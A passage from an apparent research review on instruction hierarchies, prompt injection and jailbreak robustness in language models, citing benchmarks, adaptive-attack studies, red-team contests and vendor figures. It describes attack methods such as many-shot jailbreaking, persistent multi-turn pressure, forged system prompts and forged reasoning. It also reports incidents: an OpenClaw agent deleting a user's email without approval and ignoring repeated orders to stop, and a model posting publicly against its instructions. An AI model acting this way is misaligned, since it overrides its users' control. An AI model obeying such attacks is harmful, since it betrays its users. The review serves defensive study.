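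Tool output can have authority if the developer delegates it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) describes a system whose developer tells the assistant to obey a permission checker, so the assistant must follow the checker's verdict. A document that merely claims to contain such a verdict has no authority, even if it also arrives through a tool.

### Early benchmarks

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples covering formatting rules, language tasks, password protection and tool use. It tests each task in three settings: with all instructions in one user message, with compatible instructions spread over several roles, and with a lower-ranking instruction that contradicts a higher-ranking one. GPT-4o scored 91.9% in the first setting, 91.0% in the second and 70.0% in the third. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3% in the first to 14.0% in the third. Both models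 could evidently do the tasks, so the conflict caused most of the drop.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simpler conflicts. The system message might require English and the user's message French, or one might require at least 300 words and the other fewer than 50. Six models followed a single rule 75–91% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, they followed only the system's rule in 9.6–45.8% of responses on average.

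The researchers tested every pair of rules both ways, swapping which rule was in the system message. A model that ignored which message had priority and always wrote in English would therefore obey the system message in half of the language tests. All six averages were below 50%, partly because some responses satisfied neither rule.

Pointing out the conflict didn't reliably lead a model to follow the system's rule. Llama 70B pointed out the contradiction in about a fifth of its responses, and in those it followed the user's rule 38% of the time and the system's 31%.

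In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built more realistic tests and training data from system prompts that developers had published for their own chatbots. Fine-tuning on this data improved results considerably. Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, brought uneven gains. A year later, Guo and colleagues ran three of these tests on GPT-5-Mini, which scored 82–92% before their hierarchy training and 89–96% after.

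### Scores for newer models

The broadest recent results come from McCauley and colleagues, who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user contradicted the system prompt, and in others, a tool's output contained an instruction that the user hadn't authorised. The table shows how often some of these models obeyed the higher-ranking source.

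| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On similar tasks without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%. The best models have clearly improved since 2025. However, a model that obeys its system prompt may still follow instructions from a web page, so Grok 4.20 would have looked safe to a developer who tested only the first kind of conflict.

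Compliance also depended on what the rule was about. Models kept to a list of permitted topics 97% of the time and followed a ban on one tool 90% of the time, but followed a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. Instructions in tool output succeeded more often when they changed the language or format of a reply than when they called for a forbidden disclosure or action. In the shop, a courier's note would be more likely to change how the assistant writes than to make it reveal another customer's address. The researchers couldn't rule out that this difference is partly because safety training already covers the more dangerous actions.

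The wording of the system prompt substantially affected the results. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance with that rule from 78% to 93%. Detailed warnings about tool output raised average resistance to planted instructions from 63% to 76%, but the gains varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31% to 89% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite from 32% to 35%, so a developer can't assume that a warning will work on a new model.

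Models do much worse when a prompt contains many levels of authority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction in a single message a numbered rank, with up to 12 ranks. An organisation might need this many to distinguish administrators, team leaders and ordinary members of a group chat. The instructions conflicted openly and contained no tricks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

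A response passed only if it followed every winning instruction, and each coding task had about six of these. GPT-5.4's score of 60.9% on coding with high reasoning effort would correspond to about 92% compliance per instruction if failures were independent. The number of winning instructions doesn't fully explain the low scores, because accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when the researchers kept that number constant and raised the number of ranks from 6 to 12, which also added conflicts.

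The notation for the ranks also affected the results. Replacing "Privilege 1, 2, 3" with scores in which the higher number wins lowered GPT-5.4's performance on the coding tasks by about 8 points. Changing the scores slightly without changing their order reversed the outcome on 16% of tasks, in either direction. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but the change would not affect a model that relied only on the order.

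### Three stages at which a model can fail

A benchmark score doesn't show why a model obeyed the wrong instruction. Kariyappa and Suh divide compliance into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict in favor of the higher-ranking source, and carrying out that decision in the response. They assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, using the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

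The researchers took 541 conflicts about formatting and similar rules from IHEval, along with 1,860 about protecting secrets or access. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges on other subjects between the system's instruction and the user's contradictory one. A program checked each final response. If the response failed, a language model judged whether the tested model's reasoning mentioned the relevant instructions and ranked them correctly.

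Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew, especially with formatting rules, but the main cause differed:

| Model | Formatting and similar rules | Secrets and access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | Few failures, shifting towards missed instructions as the conversation grew | Very few failures at any length |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mostly wrong ranking at first, then increasingly missed instructions | More failures, mainly wrong ranking |
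| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More failures in longer conversations | Slightly more failures with length, mostly correct decisions not carried out |

In one case, the model correctly decided which instruction took priority but did not follow it. The system message contained a secret code and an instruction not to include it in any response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The ban appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model still included the code in its pseudocode. More training on how to rank sources would not obviously prevent this, since the model had already ranked them correctly.

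These diagnoses depend on the written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that determined the answer. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence rather than a complete record. If the reasoning never mentions a rule, the model may have lost track of the rule or processed it without mentioning it.

### Forgetting a rule or failing to apply it

A smaller experiment by Kariyappa and Suh separates these possibilities better. The system prompt for Gemma-4-31B-IT contained about ten lines of general guidance, including "Only respond in English." At the end of the conversation, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted exchange and never with eight.

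The researchers then ended the same conversations with a different question, asking whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction. The model detected the conflict almost every time, even in the longest conversations. It was about as good at recognising the violation when shown its own French reply.

Every conversation in this test contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would also do well. That explanation is unlikely because, in a closely related check, Gemma detected 99.6% of conflicts over formatting and similar rules and gave a false alarm in only 0.2% of conversations without a conflict.

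The model could therefore still recall the rule at a length where the rule no longer affected its reply. None of the retrieval experiments compared recall of a rule with its effect on the reply. Asking about the rule would not have helped if the model had lost it. The question supplied a cue that was missing from the request for French.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the model had detected the conflict when it wrote in French. The question itself may have caused it to search for one. That would fit the diagnoses of longer conversations, where the rule appeared less and less often in the model's reasoning, because a model can leave out a rule when unprompted and still identify it when asked.

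Imitation is an unlikely cause, because the earlier replies were presumably in English and should have reinforced the rule. The model might also have treated a translation request as a reasonable exception, but that wouldn't explain why compliance depended on length. The inserted exchanges both lengthened the context and moved the rule further back, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also covers only one model and one rule.

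*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside a model. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the system prompt disagreed, but its internal activations predicted which instruction it would follow. By changing those activations, the researchers raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, so the model could evidently follow the system prompt in many of the cases where it normally didn't. But being able to predict the model's choice from its activations doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should take priority, and the researchers tested the intervention on only four conflicts.

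When a rule is in the context but has no effect, something has to direct the model's attention to it at the right moment.

### Asking the model to check for conflicts

Kariyappa and Suh built two such checks, which use the same model and need no training. In the input check, while the model writes its reply, a second copy checks the conversation for a conflict between the latest message and any higher-ranking instruction. If it finds one, the software discards the reply, inserts a warning that describes the conflict, and starts again. The output check tests whether a finished draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction and, if so, has the model rewrite it.

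The input check increased the median response time by 17%, and the output check by 48%. The output check can catch more violations because it also covers cases where the model decided correctly but failed to carry out its decision. It reduced violations by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on the fixed conflicts over formatting and similar rules. A general reminder to follow the hierarchy also helped considerably on those rules, but less than a warning about the specific conflict.

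The checks were less dependable on Claude. The input check raised false alarms in 12% of harmless conversations involving such rules, and the output check in 21% of harmless conversations about secrets and access. The output check also often approved refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to protect. A shop that used such a check for its refund limit would have to measure both missed violations and false alarms on its own model.

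Both checks did worse against an attacker that could revise its message. The researchers let another language model rewrite the attack up to eight times, using the result of each attempt. The input check reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and the output check reduced them by 49% and 30%. The reductions were smaller on Claude. The paper compares the 45% reduction on GPT-5.3 with an 86% reduction on conflicting instructions that did not change. The two figures come from different tasks and checks, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the attacker's ability to adapt.

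The input check detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. The output check, by contrast, mostly accepted the faulty draft as compliant. Accurate detection is therefore not enough if the same model also has to act on it.

### An opponent who does not respond

Most of these benchmarks use conflicting messages written in advance, which stay the same whatever the model does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed against their trained models and cite five earlier hierarchy studies with the same limitation. Fixed messages are useful for comparing models because every model faces the same test. They also represent accidental conflicts fairly well, since the shop's returns page doesn't change when the assistant ignores it.

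After its hierarchy training, GPT-5-Mini resisted every attack in a fixed internal test of prompt injection. But an attacker will revise their messages. When Guo and colleagues let people do this on tasks like those in training, the people still defeated the model on 11.7% of the tasks.

Results from McCauley and colleagues suggest that an average over fixed messages can hide large differences between models. They presented the planted instructions in four ways, from a plain sentence to an elaborate version with a fake boundary in the text and an instruction to change tasks. The elaborate version worked best on average, and Nova 2 Lite resisted it only 12% of the time, compared with 46% for the plain one. Grok 4.20 resisted the elaborate version more often than the plain one, 77% of the time compared with 51%. An attacker who tried all four would soon find the most effective one for each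 model.

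## Red-team experiments with adaptive attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to learn how it fails. An adaptive attacker uses the model's responses to decide what to write next. Results against such attackers are a better guide to security than scores on instruction conflicts written in advance. However, these results depend on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were running.

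### Why adversarial prompts work

Safety training teaches refusal to a model that has also learned to do what people ask. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early account of how attackers exploit these "competing objectives" by writing prompts in which refusing conflicts with another goal of training, such as following instructions closely. Indirect injection can work in a similar way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a common technique that presents the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's own task, so an agent trying to help its user has a reason to obey the attacker.

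*Jailbroken* also described mismatched generalisation, in which a model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request in a rare language or a cipher even though it has rarely been trained to refuse one in that form.

An attacker doesn't need to know which weakness a prompt exploits, because software can search for effective text. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, list methods in which a second language model refines an attack using the target's answers, and others that mutate and recombine prompts. The amount of computation required varies widely. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method that uses a model's internal gradients takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. They consider gradient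 methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long context to change what the model treats as normal. The prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker cares about. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that its effect followed a power law. If P(n) is the probability of a harmful answer after n examples, then roughly

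−ln P(n) = C·n^(−α),

where C reflects how unlikely the answer is after one example and α how quickly further examples help. Fine-tuning against the attack mainly raised C and left α about the same.

If C is 12 and α is 0.4 (values chosen only for illustration), the probability is about 0.0006% after one example, 2% after 16 and 27% after 256. If safety training doubles C, the probability after 256 examples falls to 7%, but an attacker can get back to 27% with about 1,450 examples. At 100 tokens each, those examples would take up 145,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window.

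Length alone does not explain the attack, since harmless text of the same length would contain no examples to imitate. The result fits better with the imitation that Robinette and colleagues measured and with the mixture argument. A larger context window helps the attacker by making room for more examples.

It is unclear whether the models of 2026 still follow this curve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims greater robustness to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but resisting an attacker over a long exchange is a different task from resisting one prompt full of examples.

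### Persistence over many turns

An attacker can also keep asking. Salmani and Lewis tested this on three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model simulated a user who pursued the request throughout the conversation, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

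For short conversations, the researchers generated two continuations at every turn, which gave 2,048 complete paths per run, and did ten runs. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. Depth counts the messages from both sides, so the assistant's sixth reply comes at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

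| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline happened within the first six replies. A one-message test would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem, but ten or twelve messages would have been enough to catch most of it. The persistent user did not need a disguise, a cipher or optimised text.

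More aggressive messages don't seem to explain the decline, because the classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and encourage further ones, which would be another case of imitation. But they warn that a user may still be pursuing the harmful goal indirectly in a message rated safe, such as with a harmless-looking follow-up question.

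The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, as the researchers acknowledge, because the number of turns, the repeated requests and the model's own concessions all grew together. Placing the harmful request after a hundred harmless messages could separate these factors. The study is also small, covering two requests, models of at most 26 billion parameters and a single automated judge, which may misjudge borderline medical answers. It shows that a good first refusal can be a poor guide to later replies, but not how common this is in larger commercial models.

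OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test of a flagship model. Automated attackers question the model over several turns and adjust their strategy to its answers. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product, and used attackers that had played no part in Astra's training. Astra did better than earlier models, which is encouraging evidence that its training carries over to new attackers, although these attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises.

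### Defences before and after attackers adapt

A defence can appear strong against old attacks but fail against one designed for it. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most promising. Some attacks used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, while others used evolutionary search or gradients. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

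| Approach | Defence | Automated adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |
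| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they aren't a ranking of the defences, but they show how misleading a fixed test can be. Against the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

The prompting defences show most directly what a developer can achieve with text. Spotlighting marks the trusted passages and tells the model to pay special attention to them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, much like the reminders that restored compliance in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues. A reminder helps when a model has lost track of its task, but it does little against planted text presented as part of the task, because a model can keep track of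 the task and still treat the planted text as part of it. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompts and the kinds that worked without them.

The training defences failed for a related reason. Their developers trained the models on attacks prepared beforehand, and the models learned to resist that set. Research on image classifiers had already shown that such training generalises badly. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model during training. Guo and colleagues did this for the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI now does it with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that TechRepublic describes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

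The researchers deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and knowledge of the defence, and they let the search against the filters use each filter's confidence score. A stranger attacking the shop's assistant would see only its replies. However, secrecy protected MELON less than one might expect. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this second run, and 95% when the attacker knew about it.

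On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined efforts of a large group, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. But a public chatbot realistically faces a large group of attackers.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because a better attacker may still break it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no evaluation can prove a defence secure, and that researchers should try as hard as they can to break the defences they evaluate.

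### Public competitions

The largest set of human attacks on agents comes from a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools, and each included a rule the agent was supposed to follow. In one, a shopping assistant had data showing that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun.

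More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4% of the total, got a model to break the rules. Participants succeeded in every scenario and repeatedly against every model. The success rate per session, in which a participant could try several times, was 12.7%. Both rates combine beginners with experts and first tries with refined ones, so neither shows how likely a skilled attacker is to succeed.

Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, such as unauthorised use of a tool, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. For the shop, a hidden instruction in the courier's note therefore deserves more concern than a customer who argues with the assistant.

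The most common strategies imitated a source with more authority. Some participants wrote text that looked like a new system prompt, which either added an exception to one rule or replaced all the rules. Variants of this attack broke every model in every scenario. Others forged the model's own reasoning to make the request seem to have already passed a safety check, or suggested that a new session had begun. These attacks exploit models' tendency to judge who is speaking partly by style, a weakness that Ye and colleagues found with their probes.

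The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models approached 100%. These rates are much higher than in the contest because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

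Attacks also transferred between models. Those that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt on one model and use it on another, and systems at thousands of businesses that rely on the same model can fail at the same time.

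More capable models were not reliably safer. o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable abilities but differed substantially in robustness, and longer reasoning made little difference to o3-mini's robustness. These results date from 2025, when developers put less effort into training against injection than they do now.

In a smaller contest, success depended heavily on the difficulty of the target. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event with 217 active players and eleven challenges. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The layers evidently slowed players down but did not stop all of them, and an attacker outside a contest can take longer than ten days.

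Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed these with another large public competition, this time on indirect injection. Their group included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

### Injection figures for models released in 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results when they release a model, usually in a system card. The best comparison across companies uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark. According to TechFeed, it covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Each figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

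| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 0.5%. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. However, among the models Anthropic tested as coding and computer-use agents without the finished product's additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Resisting a third party's instructions and refusing a user's own malicious request are separate skills, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden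 commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has also improved at resisting injections.

OpenAI reports how often the model withstands an attack, averaged over single queries. In tests with GPT-Red, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Direct injection succeeded against Astra in 0.01% of attempts, according to OpenAI, and against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic. These percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in use, as TechRepublic points out for Sol.

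Jailbreaks of Astra succeed more often than injections. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The jailbreak and injection results come from different sets of attacks, so they are only loosely comparable, but they still show that a model can resist nearly all injections without refusing nearly all jailbreaks.

The setting and the safeguards can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

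VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the success rate per attack attempt against Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. Without safeguards, attempts in this test succeeded about sixty times as often as single attempts against the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark. A buyer who saw only one of these two results would badly misjudge the model.

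The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The near-immunity it describes applies to the model running in Anthropic's own software, so the result may not carry over to another company's agent. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

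### From one attempt to a hundred

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and adds that this is a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If the 1% is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and more than 99% over 500. If it is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded after many attempts, it already accounts for repeated attempts.

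Measured results don't follow the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's success rates for three different numbers of attempts. The table compares them with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The last column shows the rates expected if, instead, no attempt succeeds against 37% of the targets and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against the other 63%.

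| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | Two kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The alternative fits well, but three numbers aren't enough to establish it, and other mixtures of easy and hard targets would also fit. The fit does show that the formula fails here because attempts on the same target tend to turn out alike. Opus 4.6 with its graphical interface is a more extreme case. Attackers reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, but at 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough.

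This offers a developer only limited reassurance. The targets that held out faced only the attacks in the test, and a new kind of attack might break them quickly. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it leaves out what attackers and the shop learn from earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Once one customer finds a message that gets the shop's assistant to promise a large refund, she can post it online, and other people's first attempts may then succeed most of the time. In response, the shop can block accounts that keep probing and correct its prompt when it notices the message.

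### Do falling rates show progress?

Some of the improvement is real. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, and Opus 5 failed less than half as often. Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's indirect tests was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned the test.

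It is less clear how far this extends to new attacks, because Gray Swan's benchmark is a collection of 1,130 existing ones. If the 15 attempts were drawn from that collection, none was adjusted in response to the model being tested, and the result is closer to a result from the fixed tests that misled the developers of the twelve defences. TechFeed also reports that Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark. This may have given Anthropic's models an advantage, although the published figures do not show that it did.

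The history of the previous benchmark can support either view. In 2025, the attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded against nearly every model in nearly every scenario within 100 queries. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of a system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt and almost never within 100 attempts. Gray Swan and its partners have since replaced the benchmark because, according to TechFeed, Claude models had nearly saturated it. Developers had about a year to train against these kinds of attacks, so a low score shows that they fixed known weaknesses. The attacks in the replacement still worked some of the time on every model in the table.

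The evidence on OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6, is conflicting. The company's own tests showed gains, but on Gray Swan's benchmark Sol was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.5, at 20.0% and 20.8%. One explanation is that a model trained against an automated attacker mainly gets better at resisting that attacker. OpenAI also used GPT-Red both to train Astra against injection and to test it, so the 0.21% rate needs confirmation from attackers who had no part in the training, preferably people with time, money at stake and full knowledge of the defence.

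## Incidents and observations in deployed systems

Publicized incidents in which a deployed model broke an instruction give some evidence of what happens to people who use these systems at work or at home, which contests and company tests don't show. Developers have also described how their safeguards weaken in long conversations, and security companies have searched live websites for planted instructions.

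### The OpenClaw inbox case

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had begun deleting her email without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini and instructed from her phone. She had told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

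The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction at that point. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

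Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue asking the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and the agent replying that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply is only weak evidence against the compaction account, because her question restated the rule and so put it back in the model's context. The screenshots show only the chat, not the text the model received just before it started deleting, which would show whether the summary had dropped the rule.

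Compaction explains the deletions better than it explains the ignored messages. Yue's demands to stop were the newest text in the conversation, so an earlier summary can't have removed them. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current steps, or the model may have received them and carried on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the word "stop" on its own. All her messages contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

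An instruction to be proactive may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone suggested to Yue that the agent had such instructions. She answered that she had deleted all the ones she could find from its configuration files, but might have missed some and hadn't worked that part out yet. If one remained, the agent had an instruction to act and, after compaction, no rule against it. The laboratory version by Wang and colleagues makes compaction a plausible cause, but it can't show what happened on Yue's computer.

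Accounts of the damage also differ. In its apology, the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously states that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, presents the deletion of hundreds of emails as fact. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair as saying that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

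Archived emails still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed emails for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small. It is unclear from these accounts whether Yue got her emails back. TechCrunch, whose story appears in poweredbyai.app's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), could not independently verify the incident.

The agent also told Yue that it had written the approval rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware says that text in this file effectively survives compaction. In Chen's experiments, however, compaction led to more violations even when the rule was an entry in the agent's memory. A file on disk protects a rule only if the software puts the text back into the context after compaction. A permission limit on the email account would have contained the damage whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

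OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model working on a long task had posted publicly against its instructions. As in Yue's case, there was no attacker.

### What developers say about long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken without dropping out of the context. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after people had used ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long one. In OpenAI's example, the model recommends a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

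Compaction can't remove safety training, so the statement suggests that moving a rule from the prompt into training doesn't fully protect it from a long context. The statement is consistent with the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, although their simulated user was trying to obtain harmful information and a person in distress may not be doing that. OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not explain the cause, which could be dilution, imitation of earlier replies or both.

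OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports progress, estimating that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as especially likely to cause failures. Ordinary long conversations should be easier. However, OpenAI also trained the models and published the result, and the post gives no matching figure for the earlier models. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so any such figure depends partly on who rates the responses.

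The same post estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 of every million, so even a low failure rate could affect many people.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative increases, a rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% would both count as a 50% improvement.

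The tests covered conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request, so they measured whether the model could use the long context to recognise a danger. A model could improve at this and still become less careful as a conversation goes on. To carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, OpenAI has a separate model write short "safety summaries", which it keeps for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Summaries written for one narrow purpose may therefore keep important facts that a general summary would omit, though errors matter more when they concern a person's suicide risk.

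### Anthropic's reminders

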